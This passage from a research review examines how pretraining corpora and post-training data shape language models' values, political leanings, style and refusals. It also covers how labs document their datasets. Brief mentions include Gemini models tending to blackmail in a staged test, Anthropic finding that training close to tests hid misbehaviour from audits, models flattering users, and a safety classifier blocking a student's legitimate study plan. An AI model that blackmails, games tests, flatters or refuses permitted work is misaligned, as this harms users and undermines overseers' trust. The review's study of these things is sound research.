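On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama's answers by 38 percentage points, and the model was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The datasets differ in the same way. Among the examples on the 11 topics, 72 per cent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Nobody built either dataset to teach opinions. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and the support in Alpaca looks more like a general tendency to agree than a political programme.

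Preference tuning on two standard datasets changed the model's stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal. That is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points, but it understates the effect on climate change stances, where one method raised support by 27 points. They think the effect was generally small because the better and worse answers in a typical pair differ far more in length, tone and style than in stance, so the model learns little about what to support. When the team wrote 9,453 pairs that did disagree in stance, the result depended on the algorithm. The most conservative one, which penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned state, left support for immigration almost unchanged. Another, direct preference optimisation, strongly amplified a stance that fine-tuning had already favoured, but only partly reversed one that it hadn't.

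This seems to conflict with the Olmo study, in which preference tuning was one of the two stages that changed values most, but the two tests measure different things. Much of the change in Olmo was in compliance, and a pair of answers can express the same view on immigration while differing in how readily they comply with a dubious request.

Commercial models provide similar evidence. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the released models on tests of safety and alignment. So most of the relevant behaviour was in place before reinforcement learning. The comparison can't show how much of it came from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. The team did not expect the result and doesn't extend it to other companies'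 models.

### Crossing base models with post-training data

To separate the two causes, researchers can take several base models, give each of them several kinds of post-training, and see which choice better predicts the behaviour of the resulting assistants. The numbers in this small example are invented. They give the share of answers in which four assistants support a carbon tax:

| Invented numbers | Post-training set X | Post-training set Y | Average |
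|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Base model B | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Average | 65% | 35% | 50% |

Changing the base model shifts the average by 10 points and changing the post-training set shifts it by 30. Each result is a sum of four parts,

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

where *μ* is the overall average (50), *a* is the effect of the base model (±5), *b* is the effect of the post-training set (±15) and *c* is whatever depends on the particular combination (here 0). The share of the variation that comes from post-training is *b*² / (*a*² + *b*² + *c*²), or 225/250, which is 90 per cent.

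If base model B scored 40 per cent with set X instead of 60, set X would beat set Y by 30 points on model A but by only 10 on model B. The base model and the post-training set would each account for 44 per cent of the variation, and the combination of the two for the remaining 11 per cent. The shift in values in Minder's experiment also depended on the combination.

The 90 per cent figure in the first case applies only to those four assistants. It would have been lower if X and Y had been more alike. A researcher who compared nearly identical corpora and opposite post-training sets would attribute almost all of the difference between the assistants to post-training, but would attribute almost none to it if the corpora were opposite and the post-training sets nearly identical.

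Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B (an early Olmo) and Google's T5-11B, separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and on Flan, a large collection of language tasks. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

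They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to paired questions. In a test of anchoring, for example, one version of the question asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the model would allocate more than 74 per cent. The normalised difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1. Each model's 32 scores form a list, and the distance between two lists shows how similar the models' biases are:

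| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random labels | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score measures how well each model fits its own group compared with the other one, and 1 means perfect separation. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. The table supports ranking pretraining above fine-tuning, but the effect is small. Models with the same pretrained base were only 11 per cent closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same fine-tuning data were 4 per cent closer. Most of the variation matched neither the base nor the fine-tuning data. Some of it was chance, because scores for the same bias changed noticeably between random seeds.

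T5 also has a different architecture from OLMo and more parameters, so "pretraining" in this experiment covers every choice that went into the base model, not just its corpus. The team used low-rank adaptation, as in the Grokipedia experiment, which may preserve more of the base model's behavior than full fine-tuning would. A second comparison by Itzhak and colleagues partly addresses these concerns. It examined versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. Those two base models are much more similar in design, and the assistants still grouped by base model.

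Bhatia and colleagues also used a crossed design, with four base models and two datasets, but left the effect of pretraining for others to study. The two papers' conclusions sound opposed partly because Bhatia and colleagues picked datasets for their contrast, while Itzhak and colleagues needed base models with clearly different biases. The traits studied also matter, since ordinary fine-tuning data contains plenty of opinions on public questions and probably very little that would teach or correct anchoring.

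The cleanest test would be to pretrain the same network on different corpora and then give every copy the same post-training, but Itzhak and colleagues ruled this out as too expensive. Tice and Minder did it with small models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) avoided that expense by leaving the main corpus alone and training models on synthetic documents about a constitution between pretraining and alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which constitution the documents were about. Post-training therefore doesn't simply overwrite what came before it, at least when someone wrote the earlier text to influence how the model interprets the later examples.

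Pretraining data can affect an assistant both through its own base model and through the reward model used in post-training. Many developers use a reward model to score answers, and it is itself a pretrained language model adapted for judging. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared open reward models and found that those built on Llama favoured words about agency (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion (warmth and closeness to others). The pretrained models already had the same leanings.

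### Drifting back

Another argument for the first position is that post-training comes undone so easily. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, compare a model to two springs joined end to end, one for each dataset it has learned from. The larger dataset is the stiffer spring, so a disturbance stretches it less:

$$|D_1| \, \Delta_1 = |D_2| \, \Delta_2$$

Here |*D*| is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much of its fit to that dataset the model loses after a little training on something else. If the pretraining corpus is a thousand times larger than the post-training data, the model loses its fit to the post-training data a thousand times faster than its fit to the corpus. The derivation treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together. In practice, post-training comes last, and the experiments with late documents show that order can matter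 a great deal.

In the first of two tests, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on three successive portions of a dataset and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. The training error was lower for the later copies in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in the closest). They interpret this as a pull towards the pretrained state. Another possible explanation is that a model easily returns to any state it has recently left.

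In the second test they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 bad ones. The models with the most good training deteriorated fastest at first and then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the bad examples pushed the models in a chosen direction, so the experiment can't show whether they returned to old behaviour or learned new behaviour. The deterioration matters most for open models, which anyone can train further, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own servers decides whether any further training happens.

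### Which traits come from where

How much survives seems to differ by trait. Refusal depends most clearly on post-training. Base models rarely refuse, and in the Olmo study, protective values rose when fine-tuning added examples of refusal. But pretraining also affects how firmly models learn to refuse. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) changed only the last stretch of pretraining, and this altered how later training affected refusal. The same experiment found no stable effect on flattery, persona or values, and the models' ranking on flattery flipped depending on whether the researchers scored probabilities or written answers. It is one of the few tests of how a change in ordinary-looking data affects values after later training.

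The evidence also suggests that post-training shapes political stance more than pretraining does. Bhatia's models moved quickly towards the stances in their fine-tuning data, and the political part of Olmo 3's post-training data leans further left than its pretraining corpus does. A developer's political influence could therefore come largely from the people who choose the example conversations, or from whichever assistant wrote them. No one has tested this by training base models on politically different corpora and then fine-tuning them on the same conversations.

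It is harder to say whether moral priorities survive later training. They changed a great deal during Olmo's post-training, yet Li, Minder and Tice all found that text from earlier in training could affect the assistant's values or choices. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models favour a culture's norms or a person's own preferences when the two conflict. Instruction tuning moved Llama and, slightly, Qwen towards personal preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. Each company tuned its own base model on its own data, so either the model or the data could explain the difference.

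The closest thing to evidence on factual framing is that Gemini sometimes doubts that the year is 2026. Pretraining seems the likely source, because a corpus ends before the model is released. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), the Google DeepMind team fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 requests from Olmo's data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model still doubted the date and still tended to blackmail in a staged test. With Olmo's own answers to the same requests, both behaviors largely disappeared. The choice of model to write the example answers mattered more than the base model did. This is thin support for any general claim about facts, because believing the date is very different from describing a war or a famine.

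Gemini expressed distress when testers repeatedly told it that it was wrong. Changing the requests in the fine-tuning data reduced this, but changing which model wrote the answers made little difference. After training on the same data, the Gemini base model also showed more distress than the Olmo base model, which suggests that pretraining had some influence.

Flattery probably comes from both pretraining and later training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located the parts of Llama 3.1 that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer. These parts already existed in the base model, and the ten strongest had more than twice the effect after instruction tuning (0.116, up from 0.051). The parts that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed.

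None of these experiments measured prose style, where a data team's taste would be easiest to see. Preference tuning acts directly on style, because the better and worse answers in the standard datasets differ mostly in style. If a data team favoured a certain kind of essay, the effect on the model's writing would have to survive training on thousands of judgements about length and tone. It might survive if the reward model also scores that style highly.

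### Situations that post-training doesn't cover

Post-training often has little effect in situations unlike the training examples, which suggests that it doesn't change a model's character thoroughly. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In earlier work on blackmail, Anthropic found that training on cases close to its tests improved the test results but not the results of separate automated audits. The company considers such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

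This is the best argument for the first position. Where post-training doesn't reach, a model has to fall back on something, and the habits it learned from its corpus are the obvious candidate. But it can also fall back on the rest of its post-training. The Google DeepMind team found small groups of requests, between 5 and 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data, that controlled each of Gemini's two faults. Replacing Gemini's answers to those requests with Olmo's removed the fault. Deleting the requests had almost no effect, apparently because the remaining answers contained enough related behaviour to sustain the fault.

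In pretraining as well, replacing material may have a more lasting effect than deleting it, since adding good examples to Tice's corpus had a far larger lasting effect than removing talk about AI.

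## Do models from different labs differ in character, and does their data explain it?

Experiments with altered corpora show how data can change a model. Researchers can learn little from them about the assistants people use, because no experimenter controlled how companies built those. For commercial models, researchers have to compare finished models from different labs and try to infer what caused the differences, which has proved harder than finding them.

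### Dilemmas between two values

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on requests that set two reasonable values against each other. The researchers started from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations with users, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a request for each pair. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve its IT costs, so doing the task as asked conflicts with the good of the business. The researchers also added versions in which the user already favoured one of the two values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 requests.

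Anthropic and OpenAI had made five of the models each. Google and xAI had one each, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For every request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and an automated process placed each model's answer on the scale. The disagreement on request *x* is

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\left(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v\right)$$

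where *r<sub>i</sub><sup>v</sup>* is the score of model *i* on value *v* and SD is the standard deviation. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range of the numbers, so a disagreement of 1.5, the team's threshold, means that at least two models stood three or more points apart. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 divided most of the models substantially.

Claude 4 Opus read the answers to 43,960 of the most divisive requests and listed the values that each model showed more than the others did. Claude models more often showed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, while OpenAI's models more often showed efficiency and professional excellence. Gemini and Grok more often showed emotional depth and critical thinking. Other values didn't distinguish the companies, even business effectiveness, which some models showed 4.5 times as often as others.

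A pattern shared by five models from one company is unlikely to be an accident. The patterns for Google and xAI are weaker evidence, since each rests on a single model. The researchers also chose the requests because models disagreed on them, so an ordinary user would notice the differences less often. Models from the same company disagreed too, and the researchers collected 20,790 requests that strongly divided the Claude models alone. They name pretraining data, post-training data and each company's written specification as possible causes, but tested none of them.

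### Political figures and political role-play

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures instead of asking the models for opinions. In a new conversation, each model then rated how the writer of its own description seemed to feel about the person, from very negative to very positive. The team repeated this in up to six languages and labelled each figure with the ideas that person stood for.

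Western models rated people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights relatively highly, while models from Arab countries rated them relatively low. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models mostly gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Gemini favoured progressive figures, whereas Grok gave higher ratings to advocates of national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini.

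The same model also gave different ratings in different languages. Its weights don't change when the user switches from Arabic to French, so the text it learned from in each language is a likely cause. Ratings also differed by the region where the company was based, so language can't be the whole explanation. The study's evidence doesn't fully support its title, because Buyl and colleagues recorded where each company was based, not what its staff believed. Location also affects a company's customers, its legal obligations and the text it can easily get. They say they did not try to identify causes, because developers had published too little about how they designed the models.

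*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight newer models with role-play. Each of its 20 scenarios puts the model under growing pressure over four stages. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, a privacy group asks the model's character to sue, crime falls, and the cameras then falsely flag the character as a suspect. Three judge models, including the Grok and Claude models being tested, rated how strongly each answer showed ten traits, and a formula combined the ratings into a score from −100 (entirely right-wing) to 100 (entirely left-wing). Seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, which isn't significantly different from zero because its answers varied so much. The paper also gives Grok's score as −17.8 and −22.7 elsewhere, but Grok has the lowest score by any of these figures.

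The scale's zero point may not be neutral. When Khetan and Khetan gave the three judges a deliberately balanced answer, the judges gave it similar scores, averaging 15.5. Measured from 15.5, the seven models lean left by 9 to 23 points and Grok leans right by 23.

The choice of traits also affects the result. The formula subtracts 10 from each trait's score, which runs from 0 to 20, and multiplies the result by a weight that is positive for traits counted as left-wing and negative for those counted as right-wing. "Nuanced pragmatism" has a weight of +0.875 and "moral certainty" a weight of −1, although both describe how someone argues rather than what they support. Based on the published trait scores, these two traits add 6.7 points to Claude's total and subtract 7.7 from Grok's, which accounts for about a third of the 45-point gap between them. Part of the apparent political difference is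 therefore a difference in how much the models hedge.

Any influence of Musk's politics on Grok may come from post-training rather than pretraining data, despite his plan to rewrite its corpus. Khetan and Khetan describe Grok as tuned to give assertive, "anti-woke" answers, and tuning is part of post-training. Its answers also don't always lean the same way politically. When a user in Zhang's test asked which presidential candidate to vote for, Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris.

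### Tone and formatting

The differences that users notice first are probably stylistic. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a tool to measure them and have since applied it to models as recent as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave every model the same 500 requests and paired each answer with one from GPT-4o. For each trait, a judge model then chose the answer that showed more of it, or neither. The strength of a trait is

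$$\text{strength} = (2p - 1) \times \text{relevance}$$

where *relevance* is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other, and *p* is the share of those in which it picked the tested model's. A strength of 0 means no consistent difference from GPT-4o, and 1 means that the tested model showed more of the trait every time.

Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models raise ethical considerations about equally often, and they have become more similar in how much they compliment the user. They still differ clearly in how much bold and italic text they use. OpenAI's models changed more from version to version than Claude or Gemini did, which is some evidence against the idea that a lab's models share one lasting character.

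Findeis and colleagues also compared the public release of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with an experimental version that Meta entered in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. The Arena version scored 0.97 for being more verbose, meaning that it gave the wordier answer in at least 97 per cent of pairs, and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic. If the two versions came from the same base model, as their names suggest, later training alone can produce a larger difference in style than most of the differences between companies' models.

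### What value tests pick up besides values

The patterns in Zhang's dilemmas may come largely from how readily models refuse. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, the MATS researchers who followed Olmo 3 through post-training used the same dilemmas and checked how often the answer that most strongly favoured each value was a refusal. For some values, such as intellectual property rights, it often was, so a model that refuses a lot will seem to prize those values. Across the twelve commercial models, the rankings of values correlated strongly with refusal, positively for the Claude models and negatively for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

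Refusing is a real part of a model's character, so models from different labs do still differ. But they may differ in one way rather than dozens, and that one depends mainly on post-training. Some refusals don't come from the model itself. Zhang and colleagues attribute Claude 4 Opus's many refusals on biology to a separate classifier that Anthropic runs alongside it to block dangerous requests. This classifier also blocked a student who wanted a study plan for synthetic biology. The MATS researchers wrote a new set of dilemmas that shouldn't provoke refusals, but changes in values during training still correlated with refusal, though less strongly.

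A ranking of values should also help predict what a model will do. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) built rankings from Zhang's data and found that they only sometimes predicted behaviour in situations unrelated to safety.

The choice of judge model can also affect the results, depending on the task. When Zhang's team had three models check whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification, Claude 4 Sonnet judged 48 per cent of them non-compliant and OpenAI's o3 judged 36 per cent non-compliant. The judges in PoliticsBench agreed much better, and Findeis and colleagues found that using a judge from Google's own model family shifted the scores only slightly. But all three PoliticsBench judges placed the balanced answer on the left, which shows that judges can share an error even when they agree.

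Most tests ask their questions in a single setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between countries, for example which has the cooler people. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no setting. The researchers compared every pair of settings for each model and question, and the choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and the smallest Llama the least. With no setting, which is how researchers usually ask such questions, all five models leaned further towards rich countries than they did on average.

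A second test measured how many lives in one region a model would trade for one life in another, along with many similar exchange rates. Changing the setting changed the typical rate by a factor of about 2.5, but the broad order of priorities held up much better. Tang, Pan and colleagues, in *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, tried prompts designed to change a model's values and concluded that the rankings are not stable. Large, repeated differences between labs, such as how often their models refuse, probably survive a change of setting, but fine distinctions between similar values may not.

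When choosing between countries on subjective questions, models from France, China and the United States all leaned towards poorer ones, which also complicates the link between a model and its home country.

### Recognising a model from its writing

Other researchers have tested whether a computer can tell which model wrote a text, without trying to identify the model's values. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3). It correctly identified which assistant had written new answers 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

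Shuffling the words of each answer hardly reduced the accuracy, so much of the signal lies in which words a model uses. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even when another model rephrased or translated the answers, so the models also differ in what they say. Telling the models to avoid lists, bold text and other formatting didn't hide their differences either.

To see whether the difference exists before post-training, Sun and colleagues tested the base and post-trained versions of four smaller open models, from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. The classifier scored 87.3 per cent on the base models and 96.3 per cent on the post-trained ones, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The two tests used different prompts, so the nine-point gap isn't a clean measure of what post-training adds. But post-training can't explain why the base models were already easy to tell apart.

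### How much of the difference comes from data

Base models from different companies differ in their design, training settings and random seeds as well as their corpora. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tried to separate the effects of these differences. Their classifier recognised six public base models of about the same size 85.0 per cent of the time. They then trained their own models on one shared corpus of 100 billion tokens to remove differences in data.

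The raw accuracies are hard to compare, because guessing is right one time in six with six models and one time in three with three. Suppose a classifier truly recognises a share *s* of the texts and guesses the rest at random among *k* models. Its accuracy is then

$$a = s + \frac{1 - s}{k}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad s = \frac{ka - 1}{k - 1}$$

The last column of this table gives *s*:

| What differed between the base models | Number of models | Accuracy | Guessing | Corrected for guessing |
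|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and everything else (Sun and colleagues) | 4 | 87.3% | 25.0% | 83% |
| Data and everything else (Suzuki and colleagues) | 6 | 85.0% | 16.7% | 82% |
| Size | 3 | 55.6% | 33.3% | 33% |
| Learning rate (how far each step adjusts the model) | 3 | 49.4% | 33.3% | 24% |
| Random seed | 3 | 46.1% | 33.3% | 19% |
| Starting weights only | 3 | 39.9% | 33.3% | 10% |

The random seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Models that differed only in their seed were still recognisable about a fifth of the time. Some differences between labs' models are therefore due to chance, not to anyone's taste or politics.

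When the models are trained on different data, the corrected figure rises to more than 80 per cent. Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the six public models also differ in design and training settings, and those effects don't simply add up. Six models are also harder to tell apart than three, even after the correction. The table supports the view that data matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the difference data explains.

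Two further results from Suzuki and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they trained models for ten times longer on the same data, those that differed only in their starting weights or document order became harder to tell apart. Commercial models train for far longer still, so these random differences probably matter less in them. The team also fine-tuned three base models on identical example conversations in the same order. The classifier still identified them slightly better than chance (40.8 per cent), so fine-tuning had not entirely removed the differences between the base models.

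### From the corpus to the model's text

Better evidence about data comes from a classifier trained only on corpora. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) first tested whether filtered web datasets can be told apart. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb all come from Common Crawl and went through similar steps. A small model assigned single documents to the right one of the three 74.8 per cent of the time (62 per cent after correcting for chance). With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, it scored 88 per cent, while two machine-learning researchers scored 63 per cent on the same task.

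They then trained the classifier on documents from RefinedWeb, DCLM's filtered corpus and FineWeb-Edu, and tested it on text from three base models, each trained on one of these corpora. It matched 89.15 per cent of the text to the right corpus, close to its 89.76 per cent on real documents. Because the classifier had never seen any model's writing, it must have recognised traces of the corpus rather than quirks of a model's design or random seed. This is the clearest demonstration that one team's filtering choices show up in what a base model writes.

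An engineer's choice of extraction tool can leave a more visible trace in a model than anyone's convictions do. DCLM's builders used a tool that puts blank lines between sentences, which makes the corpus easy to spot. FineWeb-Edu has an unusual amount of science and education because its builders chose it for that. Layout explained a good part of the difference between C4 and FineWeb, and removing it cut classification accuracy from 87 per cent to 72. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the documents without unnecessary formatting, accuracy fell to 66 per cent, still above chance. Suzuki's classifier relied on similar traces, such as heading marks for Mistral and, for a Japanese model called Sarashina, the string "XXXX" that often masks email addresses and phone numbers.

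Mansour and Heckel replaced the word "bias" in an early version of their paper with "fingerprint" so that readers wouldn't take it to mean social prejudice. A classifier can tell two bodies of text apart even when they contain the same political views. Falcon and Pythia, whose corpora are RefinedWeb and The Pile, were two of the six models that Suzuki's classifier distinguished well, yet Ceron and colleagues found that the political stances in those two corpora are nearly identical.

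Mansour and Heckel also trained seven copies of one small network, each on 3.2 billion tokens from a different corpus, which isolates the effect of the data. They measured each copy's perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. On DCLM text, perplexity was 32 for the copy trained on DCLM and 55 for the copy trained on C4. They didn't test the models for values, and models this small could hardly have answered such a test.

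### What different labs' models share

If companies draw on much the same web, their models should share leanings, including mistaken ones. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as arranged marriage and caring for parents. The user came from one of ten countries. Two other models rated each piece of advice from 1 (puts the group first) to 5 (puts the individual first), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with World Values Survey responses from the user's country.

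All three models gave more individualist advice than expected from the surveys, by 0.92 points for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The gap was widest for Nigeria. Their advice about work, however, was a little more deferential to managers than expected. Japan was the one country where all three were too collectivist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an old stereotype in the training text.

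A shared mistake is better evidence of a common source than a shared correct answer, because there are many ways to be wrong. But a model that gave everyone much the same advice would also look too individualist in collectivist countries and too collectivist in individualist ones, including Japan, which had the most individualist survey score of the ten. The two judges' ratings also correlated only moderately, at 0.575.

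Jeripity Venkata infers that Claude and GPT-5.4 scored almost identically because of shared training, and suggests that Claude's constitution, which emphasizes personal autonomy, helps to explain its score. The study tested neither explanation, and the second is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4 scoring nearly the same without that constitution.

Models could be alike because they share pretraining data, but also because one company trained its model on answers from another's assistant. Mansour and Heckel found that their small classifier couldn't tell DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's on one popular set of prompts, although it could separate every other pair of assistants. They suspect that DeepSeek trained on GPT-4o's answers to those prompts. To check that such training could have this effect, they fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 30,000 GPT-4o answers. A stronger classifier's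 accuracy at telling the Qwen model's answers from GPT-4o's fell from 97 per cent to 80. Post-training data can therefore pass one company's choices about style to another company's model.

Companies may also be trying to please the same users. Findeis and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena favour longer, more structured answers over concise ones. Labs that train towards such votes will end up with similar assistants, whatever their pretraining data contains.

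If the individualism comes from the web, base models from different labs should already show it, but if it comes from borrowed answers or similar voters, it should appear only after post-training. Neither the audit of individualism nor Zhang's dilemma study included a base model. PoliticsBench lists one of its Qwen models as a base version but elsewhere gives it a name that suggests it isn't one, and it scored almost the same as the tuned version.

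### Attributing a lab's character to its data

Filtering choices recognisably affect how a base model writes, and finished assistants from different labs differ in how they refuse, format and argue. Nobody has publicly linked these differences between assistants to filtering choices at a commercial lab. The differences in character that researchers have measured most reliably are those that post-training controls most directly, so they more likely come from the people who write example conversations and specifications than from the people who filter web pages. Most of the leanings that seem to come from the corpus, such as the leftward tilt of the English-language web, are shared across labs.

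One team's taste could still have a smaller effect, particularly on prose, which these comparisons hardly covered beyond formatting and word choice. An outsider would need a lab's base model and a record of its corpus to detect this effect, and neither is public for Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

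## What do developers record and publish about their data choices?

An outsider who wants to trace a model's character to its corpus needs a record of what the corpus contains and, ideally, why the developers chose it. Researchers proposed standard forms for such records in 2018 and 2019. A few teams now publish nearly everything about their data, but the companies behind the most widely used models publish very little.

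### Standard forms

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that datasets come with a datasheet, like those that list an electronic component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their form has about 50 questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. They wanted dataset builders to read the questions before collecting any data and to answer them manually, because writing down an assumption might lead someone to change it.

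Many of the questions in "Datasheets for Datasets" concern a dataset's contents, including how many items it has, where they came from, what errors they contain and whether the people in them consented. A few ask for reasons, such as why the dataset was created or why a sample doesn't represent the larger collection it was drawn from. A quality filter would come under cleaning, which has only three questions: what processing the builders did, whether they kept the raw data and whether they released the software. A team could answer all three without explaining why it chose one set of good examples for its filter over another.

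Also in 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language data. A data statement starts with a "curation rationale", in which the builders explain which texts they included and what they were trying to achieve. It also describes the people involved. Gebru and colleagues note that Bender and Friedman thought it could be valuable to record the native language or social position of whoever labels the text. For a filter trained on pages that Reddit users voted for, this would mean describing Reddit's users.

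Researchers, mostly at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. A model card describes what a finished model is for, how well it works and for whom. It includes a section on training data, but the template allows developers to give minimal information if they can't share more. The system cards that AI companies now publish with new models are much longer documents in the same tradition.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared the documentation of public datasets and found that builders most often described a dataset's uses, followed by the motivation for creating it. They said least about how they collected and processed the data, so readers often can't tell how the builders decided what to keep.

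### Olmo 3 as a fully open model

Many companies release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and call the model open. The Allen Institute for AI releases more. In his talk, Heineman defines a fully open model as one released with its weights, copies saved at different points in training, all the data, the code, detailed recipes and documentation.

Readers can download both the 6-trillion-token Dolma 3 mix used to pretrain Olmo 3 and the 9-trillion-token pool from which the team drew it, and can compare the two to see what the team favoured. The pool has 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and the mix has 152 billion, so the model trained on each of those tokens about four and a half times. The team cut general web text from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion. Each mathematical token in the pool therefore got about eight times as much weight as a token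 of general web text. The pool holds only documents that passed the first filters, but Common Crawl and the filtering code are public, so anyone with enough computing power can find out what those filters removed.

Ettinger and colleagues also describe the experiments behind many of their choices. To test a source for midtraining, they usually trained a model on 5 billion tokens from it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. In 80 such runs, they tested 25 sources of mathematics and kept five. They included questions made from Reddit threads because these raised the score on the MMLU examination by 3 points.

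Some of the results show the trade-offs between data choices. A trial mix heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning scored 60.8 on mathematics, against 27.5 for a mix heavy in question answering. On multiple-choice questions outside science and technology, it scored 69.6 against 78.1. The final mix scored 57.3 on mathematics and 77.4 on the multiple-choice questions. Experiments cannot determine how many points of general knowledge a point of mathematics is worth, but these scores let a reader see the balance the team chose. Heineman also reports that, early in training, a model trained on the Olmo 3 data predicted ordinary web text worse than one trained on the Olmo 2 data, but predicted mathematics and code better.

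The reasons are less complete than the contents. These are the ones that the main text of the Olmo 3 paper gives for seven decisions:

| Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| Remove bank statements and similar documents from the PDFs | Nobody meant them for the public |
| Make a new set of rewritten mathematical pages instead of using an existing one | The existing set had licence restrictions |
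| Drop four of the five kinds of synthetic text in an NVIDIA dataset | They worked less well than natural text |
| Use Explain Like I'm Five as an example of good text | The DCLM project had done so |
| Turn certain Reddit forums into exam questions | The forums were "academically-relevant" |
| Start a special crawl from certain websites | The team deemed them "high value" |
| Keep the most recent of several near-copies | None |

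The removal of private documents is the decision in the table that the team explains best, and the one most openly based on ethics. Ettinger and colleagues point out that a conference paper and a bank statement may both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper's author expects strangers to read it. They had people work out which kinds of document were unsuitable, then used a language model to find them, which removed 4.9 per cent of the PDFs left at that stage. They don't explain in the main text what makes a website valuable or a forum academic. Personal taste could have influenced these choices most, although both sources also had to raise test scores to stay in the mix.

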